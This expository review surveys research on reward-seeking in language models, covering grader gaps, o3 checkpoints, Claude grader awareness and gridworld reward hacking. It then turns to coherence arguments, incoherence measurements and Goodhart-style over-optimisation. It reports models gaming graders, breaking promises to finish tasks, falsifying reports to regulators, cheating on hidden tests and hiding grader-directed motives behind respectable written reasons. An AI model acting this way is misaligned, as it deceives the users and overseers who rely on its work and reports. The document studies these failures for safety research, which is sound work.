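The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned. Learning only a narrow trick would not explain why a model changed its programming style to suit the grader, so the larger gap suggests that training to cheat made gpt-oss-120b more reward-seeking in general. The evidence for Kimi K2.5 is weaker, partly because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have less effect on a model from another company. But Redwood had also independently formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

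Redwood's training rewarded cheating directly, though. An ordinary training run, in which developers try to reward good work, might not have the same effect.

### The o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. From each checkpoint they made 36 altered copies, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of beliefs. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

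On average, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority the documents set against the grader. The gap between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that o3 had simply become more responsive to authorities in general. It also helps to rule out that the later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents, since that should have affected every pair. The increase in the grader gap was clear on short programming tasks but much less certain on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

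The researchers also tested whether the model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. In one test, the model needs an editing tool to finish a programming task. It has to ask a supervisor for access, and the supervisor makes it promise never to use that tool, so it can't both keep its promise and finish the task. The researchers tested two copies of each checkpoint. One had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

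| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly as often before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore made little difference, while learning that it rewards honesty made the model keep its promise in 91% of runs. A habit of finishing tasks no matter what can't easily explain this difference, because the task was the same each time. The model wasn't simply obeying its developers either, since the copy that kept its promise had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

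A second test gave similar results. The model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator, and refusing would have bad consequences. Its beliefs about the grader affected its decision only slightly at the early checkpoint but strongly at the late one.

This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking. It comes from a single training run, and mostly from short, simple tasks. The method also depends on the assumption that training on the documents changed only the beliefs they described. Højmark and colleagues usually trained each altered copy only once, but when they repeated one case five times with overlapping sets of documents, the final rates differed by no more than four points.

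The results don't meet Turner's conditions, which require a model to choose its reward signal over completing the task and to try to influence that signal. In the promise test, the late checkpoint treated completing the task as the way to get the reward. It changed its behaviour when the grader's standards changed, but it had no reward counter to tamper with.

### Signs of grader awareness inside Claude

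Anthropic has also looked for awareness of graders in its models' internal activity. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which translates that activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. The descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic treats the resulting figures as rough estimates.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report published with the model, describes a search through tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of them, the search found signs that the model was thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own writing had mentioned. The model seemed to be adapting its work to game the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, a figure that includes episodes whose prompts did refer to grading.

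Early in training, Opus 4.8 also sometimes wrote openly about graders. In one case, a user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, according to the computer's clock. The model speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date and reasoned about how to satisfy the grader, instead of asking the user what to do. Anthropic found such cases concerning because they suggested that the model, at that stage, cared more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding.

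Awareness of a grader needn't affect what a model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an experiment on another version of that model. In programming tasks where the model had the best opportunities to game its grader, its awareness of graders increased during training, although most of this awareness was passive. The researchers then weakened the patterns of internal activity associated with this awareness to see what would change.

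With those patterns weakened, the model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions, and it earned less reward. These habits therefore depended partly on its awareness of being graded, which is evidence of a mild form of reward-seeking. The researchers noticed little change in the substance of its programs and no serious increase in misbehaviour.

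Another experiment suggests that habit also played a role. When the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like requests from real users, the model showed fewer of these habits of presentation, but its awareness of graders fell only modestly. The training prompts must therefore have encouraged the habits in some other way too.

### Language models in gridworlds

The earliest experiments on gaming used much simpler agents in small artificial worlds. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a set of these worlds, known as gridworlds, for language models by drawing each grid with text characters. In several of them, an agent earns an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures how well it does what the designers intended. The prompts identified the character the model controlled and its available moves, but didn't state the goal or explain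 the reward.

One world is a boat race in which an agent should go round a circuit and earns points for crossing certain squares in the right direction. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares, which looks like the boat circling its lagoon in CoastRunners. But its average observed reward was only about 9, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps as intended, got 24. A competent reward-seeker would therefore have raced properly. The loop looks more like a mistake that GPT-5-mini kept repeating, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

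In another test environment, a supervisor is sometimes present, and the agent can take a shortcut that the designers don't want it to use. All four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A reward-seeker that understood the supervisor's role would have avoided the shortcut when the supervisor was present. However, the prompt didn't explain that role, so the models may not have understood it.

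Good scores could be just as misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well in a world that tests whether an agent avoids interfering with its own interruption. But it had misidentified the interruption square as an object to collect, and walked straight onto it. When the world shut it down, it interpreted the shutdown as having picked up the object.

The researchers also told another version of Qwen, which doesn't reason at length, that its goal in the boat race was to complete laps. Its average hidden reward rose from about −9 to 22, so it had originally scored badly partly because it hadn't been told the goal. Its new score was still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking had achieved without being told.

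Finally, Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models on the observed reward. Training tended to increase the difference between observed and hidden reward. The models started out competent enough to find a strategy that brought some reward, and settled on it before they had tried the safer alternatives. The update rule can strengthen only the actions a model tries, so the result is evidence for learned habits and doesn't require the models to have thought about reward.

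### Why a model's reasoning doesn't settle its motive

Reading a model's written reasoning may be easier than changing its beliefs or examining its internal activity, but it can miss reward-seeking because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Each checkpoint therefore took such actions without mentioning a grader in at least 7% of runs.

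A model can also give a more respectable reason in its written reasoning than its real one. Anthropic describes a programming task in which the project's records contained the finished solution. The model looked at the solution and justified its own choices as good engineering. But the autoencoder's output indicated that the model was internally representing the need to make its work look like good engineering rather than an attempt to match the grader.

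Asking models directly is no more reliable. Ozer and Nti gave seven models descriptions of workplace dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it, but it cheated in 86% of its runs on a real programming task.

Even a sincere reference to reward is ambiguous. A model that writes "the grader probably checks this" may want the grader's approval, or it may be using the grader's likely standards to interpret an unclear request, as a student might use a marking scheme to interpret an exam question. The two motives lead to the same work unless the grader's standards differ from what the user wants.

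The grader gap reveals that difference, but not why a model sides with the grader. Both the fitness-seekers and the schemers that Redwood Research describes might follow the grader closely, but a schemer would have no reason to continue once the grader could no longer affect its plans.

### From checkpoints to released models

Much of the evidence for reward-seeking comes from models that nobody outside the companies has used. The late o3 checkpoint had no safety training. Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4.8 speculate openly about graders early in training, but found no clear instances of this in the final version. Anthropic's models may also behave differently in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of grading. The company found little awareness of graders when it examined programming work that its staff had given Opus 4.8.

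Safety training might remove reward-seeking, or it might only teach a reward-seeking model that graders reward honesty in certain kinds of test. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise when it had learned something like this. Such a model would pass tests that resembled its training but might still cheat elsewhere.

Released models do cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The cheating was clearly aimed at the scoring process, but one can't tell from METR's count whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have behaved differently if it had believed the grader rewarded something else.

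In direct measurements of two released models, gpt-oss-120b had a grader gap of 33 points on short programming tasks before Redwood trained it to cheat, while Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2. Some sensitivity to graders can therefore remain in a finished model, but the amount seems to vary greatly between models.

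## Whether capable agents act on one consistent goal

A language model might favour its grader on one task, its user on the next, and neither on a third. It could be pursuing one hidden goal throughout, or it might have no single goal.

Anyone who calls an agent a narrow optimiser makes two claims about it: that one utility function accounts for all its choices, and that this function depends on one simple quantity. People often run these claims together, but either can be true without the other. Suppose the factory agent ranks days by

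$$U = \text{clips} - 2\times\text{metres of wire wasted} - 5{,}000\times\text{injuries}$$

Suppose a formula sets how an agent trades off clips, wire and injuries. The agent will waste 10 metres of wire if that brings more than 20 extra clips, and it will give up 4,999 clips to prevent an injury. Engineers could add hundreds of terms, for noise, customers' moods and the beauty of the clips. The agent would still have a single utility function, because the formula would settle every trade-off, but the function would no longer be narrow. Conversely, an agent might have narrow interests, caring only about clips and wire, but have no rate at which it would exchange one for the other. No single utility function would then represent its interests.

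The usual argument that capable agents will be consistent supports only the first claim. Even if the argument succeeds, an agent's utility function could have hundreds of terms.

### Paying to go in circles

Omohundro's agent with circular preferences wasted its resources by driving between three cities. A trader can profit from preferences like these. Suppose the factory agent prefers steel wire to copper, brass to steel, and copper to brass, and will pay £1 to swap a spool for one it prefers. It starts with a spool of copper and £30. The trader offers steel for the copper, then brass for the steel, then copper for the brass, and the agent pays £1 each time. It ends up with the copper it started with and £27. After ten rounds of these three swaps, it has the same copper and no money.

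Decision theorists call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If it had refused every trade, it would have the same wire and £30 more. An agent that ranked brass above steel and steel above copper, without also ranking copper above brass, would have paid at most £2 before it stopped trading.

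According to the coherence argument, which generalises from this case, any agent whose choices don't fit expected utility maximisation will follow a dominated strategy in some situation. Sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies, so they will choose as expected utility maximisers would, even if they don't calculate expected utility.

### The four axioms

Supporters of this argument often cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's preferences fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

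- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes brass at least as much as steel, and steel at least as much as copper, it likes brass at least as much as copper.
- Independence: if it prefers brass to steel, it also prefers a 50% chance of brass to a 50% chance of steel, provided the other half of each lottery is the same.
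- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then B is worse than some lottery between A and C and better than some other lottery between them.

When the axioms hold, a theorist can work out the agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose a factory fire has a utility of 0 and a day with 1,000 clips has a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a certain 900 clips and a lottery with a 95% chance of 1,000 clips and a 5% chance of a fire, then 900 clips has a utility of 0.95.

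The theorem doesn't mention money pumps or dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), EJT goes through the other results people cite and finds the same gap. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. EJT also says that Omohundro's derivation overlooks completeness and continuity.

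A commenter called the post's title "just straightforwardly wrong", arguing that the theorems exist and are relevant to coherence. EJT replied that a coherence theorem, in the sense the argument requires, would prove that every agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and that none of these theorems does. This disagreement is mostly about what to call the theorems. The more important issue is whether a money pump exists for each axiom.

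The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but they aren't equally strong. An agent that violated continuity might give up one clip to avoid any chance of a fire, even one in a trillion. That may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a little extra safety for its clip. EJT also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness.

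### Gaps in an agent's preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences can still choose whenever it has to, because it can choose arbitrarily between two options without being indifferent between them. EJT's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg would make an exactly indifferent person choose it, but somebody who can't compare the two might still have no preference. EJT calls this a preferential gap.

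A trader might try to exploit the agent's lack of preference between the egg and the album. The agent owns the egg, and the trader offers to swap it for the album. If the agent accepts, the trader offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference in either trade, so it might accept both and end up with its original egg and a dollar less.

The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it can't take the egg minus a dollar under this rule, so it keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

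EJT proves that the rule never forces the agent to pass over an option for one it likes less, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will meet, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule did force this. The forbidden option must be worse than something the agent gave up earlier, so by transitivity the remaining option is worse than that too. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that everything it could get was worse than what it had, and it wouldn't have made the earlier trade.

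A simpler rule, which EJT credits to John Wentworth, is to trade only for something strictly better. It defeats the trader with the egg, but if the trader offers the album for the egg and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, the agent refuses the first trade and misses the dollar.

Gustafsson would object to EJT's rule because he thinks the rationality of a choice shouldn't depend on options that are no longer available. EJT answers that the argument about AI depends on predicting what advanced agents will do, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences has good reason to consider the options it has turned down.

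But the rule also makes the agent more like a maximiser. After the first trade, the agent behaves as though it ranked the album above the egg minus a dollar, although it had no such ranking before. Each arbitrary choice settles some later ones. After many trades, the agent may be hard to tell apart from an expected utility maximiser, even if a different first choice would have made it resemble a maximiser with a different utility function.

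The commenter who disliked the title challenged EJT to describe a powerful, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem very dumb. The commenter also pointed out that a single violation of the theorem's assumptions, in a situation that never arises, is enough to make the theorem inapplicable without making an AI any less of a maximiser in practice. That seems right. EJT shows that incomplete preferences needn't be a handicap, but not that advanced AI will have many of them by default. Designers could introduce them on purpose, though, and EJT has proposed doing so to build corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down.

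### Whether anyone will run the pump

An agent with circular preferences loses nothing until somebody exploits those preferences. To do so, a trader has to know what the agent prefers, want to take advantage of it, and have the right goods to sell. A dishonest trader also has simpler methods, such as lying about the quality of the goods or threatening to burn down the agent's factory, which work on a perfect expected utility maximiser too.

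Consistency also has drawbacks. Exact maximisation over a detailed description of the world takes more computation than any machine could do. An agent could also use the effort of removing circular preferences to make better predictions of the price of wire instead. An agent with circular preferences may even have a reason not to build a successor without them. Suppose the agent prefers brass to steel, steel to copper, and copper to brass, while its successor ranks brass above steel and steel above copper. The successor will pay to exchange copper for brass, which the present agent sees as paying for something worse.

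Successful organisations often tolerate circular preferences. Suppose a company's three directors vote on whether to expand the factory, refurbish it or sell it. The first ranks the options in that order. The second prefers refurbishing, then selling, then expanding, and the third prefers selling, then expanding, then refurbishing. By two votes to one, the board prefers expanding to refurbishing, refurbishing to selling, and selling to expanding. Its preferences are circular, yet companies that decide by majority vote survive in competitive markets.

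For these reasons, capable agents may fix some inconsistent preferences and leave others, rather than repairing themselves as thoroughly as Omohundro expected. An agent that buys wire every day would lose money every day if its preferences for wire were circular, so either the agent or its developers would probably fix them. But the agent might never fix circular preferences among options it was unlikely to encounter. We should therefore expect capable agents to come close to maximising expected utility in familiar situations, but be less confident that they will do so in unfamiliar ones.

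### The robot that only twitches

Even this weaker prediction means little unless there are limits on what the utility function can depend on. Everitt and colleagues mention in passing that every policy is optimal for some utility function. If $\pi(h)$ is the action a policy takes after the history $h$, the function can be

$$u^\pi(h,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

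The agent gets full utility at every step by doing whatever its policy already led it to do.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, uses this construction to argue that an agent can maximise expected utility without having a goal. A robot that constantly twitches maximises the expected value of a function that rewards exactly those twitches, and a similar function exists for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Nobody can run a money pump on the robot, because it isn't trying to keep anything, but it would be strange to say it has a goal. A robot that planned to twitch as often as possible over its lifetime might guard its power supply, but one whose motors followed a random number generator wouldn't, even though the construction provides a utility function for it as well.

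The same trick makes the agent that kept buying wire count as a maximiser. We can describe it as wanting steel at noon, brass at one o'clock and copper at two, so that each purchase gave it what it wanted. If utility can depend on the whole history, every agent is a maximiser, and the coherence argument's conclusion rules out no behaviour. The conclusion does rule out some behaviour if utility can depend only on the wire and money the agent ends up with, but then somebody has to show that the agent cares only about those things.

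Shah argues against inferring goals from intelligence, but doesn't deny that people might build agents with goals. Shah expects an agent that calculates with an explicit utility function to usually pursue a goal, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but maintains that coherence and goals are connected in an important way. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the coherence arguments give a reason to expect AI to move towards goals, even if they don't prove that it will have them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but allows that agents may tend to become more coherent.

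Training is the most plausible source of such a tendency. If engineers reward the factory agent for the number of clips in the bin at the end of the week, the update rule will make circular trades less likely, because they use up money that could have bought wire. Some function over histories would rate those trades highly, but an agent that followed it would earn less reward. This is a good reason to expect trained agents to care about results, but it depends on what developers reward, and it would apply less to an agent trained mainly to be polite and honest.

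An agent acts on a goal, in a useful sense, to the extent that a short utility function predicts its behaviour in new situations. "More clips are better" is short, and it predicts what a clip-maximising agent will do with a new machine or a new supplier. The function $u^\pi$ is as long as a complete description of the agent's policy and predicts nothing beyond that description. Experiments are needed to test whether short utility functions predict the behaviour of current models.

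### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently models fail. The name comes from an earlier suggestion by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts. If $y$ is the correct answer, $X$ is the model's answer on a particular run, and $\mu$ is its average answer, then

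$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(X-y)^2]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(\mu-y)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when every run goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the errors cancel out on average. For example, suppose three factory machines cut wire to length, and the target error is 0 millimetres.

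| Errors in millimetres | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 3, equally often | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

An agent that skilfully pursued the wrong goal should resemble the machine in the top row. The machine in the middle row is never right, but it doesn't favour any particular wrong length.

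Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems from SWE-bench, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Models usually attempted each item at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of lengths. For the software problems, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

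The clearest result was that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared within single questions. When the researchers split a model's attempts at the same question into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts were noticeably more incoherent, although the two groups had similar accuracy. By contrast, telling models to reason for longer reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller.

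Larger models weren't consistently more or less coherent. In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also studied optimisers directly by training small networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. This experiment is the most relevant to the idea of learned optimisers, but the networks were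 tiny and had only one simple procedure to copy.

Averaging several attempts made o4-mini more consistent. In the wire-cutting example, averaging four independent cuts by the machine that errs by 1 or 3 millimetres would reduce the variance from 1 to 0.25 and leave the squared bias at 4, so incoherence would drop from 0.2 to about 0.06. An agent in the real world often can't average its attempts, because an action such as cutting a piece of wire can't be repeated on the same piece.

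Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI's failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue that systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of their kind. That argument is weak by itself, because the same is true of systems that do almost any specific thing exactly, and developers don't choose systems at random.

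The evidence also includes an older survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* wasn't persuaded, because AI develops very differently from people and animals. The survey is weak evidence anyway, since only about a dozen people did the ranking.

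### What incoherence leaves out

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If squared bias falls from 6 to 0.2 and variance from 4 to 0.8, incoherence doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, although the model's answers vary much less.

The formula for software problems has a related quirk. If a model passes a certain test with probability $p$, its error on that test is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Incoherence is therefore

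$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

On a single test, a model's incoherence equals its pass rate, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the model goes from passing 10% of the time to 90%. A high figure therefore needn't mean that the agent is confused. This doesn't explain why longer attempts were more incoherent, since they scored about the same as shorter ones. It also doesn't apply directly to the comparisons of model size, which used multiple-choice questions.

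A more basic limitation is that the measure compares a model's answers with the task's target, not with the model's own aims. Suppose a factory agent wants its owners to give up on paperclips, so it ruins the wire by cutting it 2 millimetres too long or too short, choosing at random to avoid suspicion. Its incoherence is 1, even though every cut serves its goal. A machine that always cuts 2 millimetres too long because its ruler is bent has an incoherence of 0, even though it has no goal. Even when an agent works honestly towards one steady aim, it may take a different route each time.

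Hägele and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They note that bias is defined only relative to a target, and they chose tasks in which they thought the training objective matched what people wanted. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. They worry that if the training objective is wrong, the second part will come to dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. The boat that circled its lagoon had a wrong training objective, which is the kind of failure their tasks left out. Their results are therefore evidence that models become less consistent during long tasks, but only weak evidence that a capable model won't consistently pursue the wrong goal.

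They did try to measure consistency without a target. They converted each answer to open-ended versions of the safety questions into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how widely the answers spread. Answers varied more on questions that led to longer reasoning. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time. That is hard to reconcile with a strong, settled wish to stay switched on, if the model was answering sincerely.

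### Asking models what they prefer

Mazeika and colleagues reached a more orderly picture in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models about their preferences. They described two outcomes, asked the model which it preferred, and repeated this for many pairs from a list of about 500 outcomes. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that

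$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. If $x$ has an average utility of 1, $y$ has an average of 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better than smaller ones, and their preferences were less often circular. Their choices between lotteries over outcomes also came closer to what expected utility theory predicts.

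This doesn't contradict the results on incoherence. A model might rank outcomes in the same order every time and still fail at a long programming task in a different way on each attempt. A longer task gives the model more chances to go wrong, while choosing between two sentences takes only one step.

The method can't easily distinguish indifference from the gaps EJT describes, because a model that has to pick one of two options can't reply that it has no preference. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choice shifted. A model may also favour whichever option comes first, which looks like indifference if the researchers present each pair in both orders and average the results.

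Consistent answers might also come from the training text. People often write that curing a disease is better than losing a wallet, so a model that predicts text well could reproduce a consistent ranking without having goals of its own. And a model might not act on the preferences it reports, as Ozer and Nti found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even if we accept the fitted utilities as real preferences, they support only the claim that a model has a single utility function. That function assigns values to 500 outcomes about health, money, politics and many other topics, so it is very different from that of a paperclip maximiser, which values only paperclips.

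### Tasks that take a person a day

To finish a long task, an agent must keep to its objective and recover from its mistakes, so the length of the tasks models complete is indirect evidence of consistency. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure of this length, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

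Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. That chance is 50% for a model with a one-hour horizon and about 2.5% for one with a 27-hour horizon, because $0.975^{27}$ is roughly 0.5. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, so we may learn little from the mistakes that accumulated in their longer attempts about how far a current model can work before it loses track. A large share of failures could still be inconsistent, since METR's horizon doesn't depend on whether a model fails in the same way each time.

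Under the same assumption, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine hours. The limit may be even shorter for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates are extrapolations from other benchmark scores, not METR's direct measurements, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone who treats a horizon as a general measure of persistence.

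Models also do less well where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues, though, find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. A failure on such a task might also come from poor judgement rather than from the model ceasing to pursue its goal.

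Time horizons also measure how long the work would take a person, not how long the model spends on it. A model that finishes a day's programming in twenty minutes only had to stay on task for twenty minutes, though it may have taken thousands of steps.

The goal in these tests comes from the task. A model that completes 27 hours' worth of programming has kept to the goal it was given, and in its next session it may work just as persistently towards the opposite one. It could be a single-minded optimiser within each task without having a goal of its own across tasks. To find out, researchers would have to test whether one simple goal predicts its choices across many tasks, including tasks where that goal conflicts with the instructions.

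## What follows for the arguments about power-seeking and over-optimisation

A model that works steadily on whatever task it is given is not a paperclip maximiser, and neither is one that favours its grader in some settings. But people use the narrow optimiser mainly to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and parts of that argument may hold for other kinds of agent. In its standard form it has four premises:

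1. The agent pursues a fixed objective.
2. That objective matches what people want only imperfectly.
3. The agent is extremely competent.
4. Resources, survival and similar means would help it achieve almost any objective.

The first three premises support a worry about over-optimisation, in which a competent agent pursues its objective so far that a small mismatch becomes a disaster. The fourth adds a worry about power-seeking, in which the agent takes resources from people and prevents them from switching it off. Either could happen without the other. For example, an agent that ran a power grid by the wrong measure could cause a disaster without seeking more control than it already had.

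### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Such a measure is often called a proxy because it stands in for something else.

Suppose the factory agent's measured objective is the number of clips in the bin, but the owners want clips that hold paper. The agent can make the wire thinner in up to ten steps. Each step yields 100 more clips, but a growing share of them are too weak to use.

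| Steps of thinning | Clips counted | Share that hold paper | Usable clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 96% | 1,152 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 84% | 1,176 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 64% | 1,024 |
| 8 | 1,800 | 36% | 648 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0% | 0 |

An agent that could take only four steps would serve the owners well, but a more skilful agent with the same objective would leave them with nothing to sell. The count keeps rising after the fourth step, so the objective gives the agent no reason to stop there.

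The damage occurs because raising the count uses up something the owners care about but the count doesn't measure. If thinner wire affected only the colour of the clips, the owners would lose nothing. Ordinary measurement error is also less serious. If the camera miscounted by a few clips at random, the day with the highest count would probably have fewer clips than reported, but still more than an average day.

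Even a small error in the objective can be enough. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, which in the factory could be waiting for an order, setting up the machines and shipping the order. The daily reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for setting up and 20 for shipping. The agent waits 100 days for an order on average. If it sets up and ships every time, it earns 19 in 102 days, or about 0.19 a day.

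Now suppose the engineers give the agent a reward of 1 for setting up, because setting up leads to shipping. An agent that sets up forever gets a measured reward of 1 a day, while one that ships gets 21 in 102 days, or about 0.21 a day. So the agent never ships, and the owners lose 1 a day, the worst possible result in this example. Van Roy describes a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers trained an agent on people's judgements of short stretches of play, and it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

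Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI the severe form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default. Designers can't write down exactly what they want, and training never produces a model that fully satisfies even the objective they did write down. Nobody can describe the resulting gap mathematically, so nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

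This is a better argument for caution than for a prediction of disaster, since ignorance about the gap isn't evidence that it is harmful. The factory's owners could also find the turning point by testing some clips after each step, but only if they could see the damage as it happened and undo it.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that strong optimisation leads to disaster under certain conditions. In its model, a designer has a true reward function $r^*$ that gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything the agent will observe over several years. The agent receives a proxy reward function $\hat r$, which contains only some information about $r^*$. It learns how the world works and then follows the policy with the highest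 expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two benchmarks. The first is the true reward from the best policy that uses no information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained neural network is a typical policy of this kind. A humanoid robot controlled by one would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the true reward when an expert agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. That agent could rearrange the world and would have no reason to preserve what people value. They expect the second benchmark to be far lower, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two.

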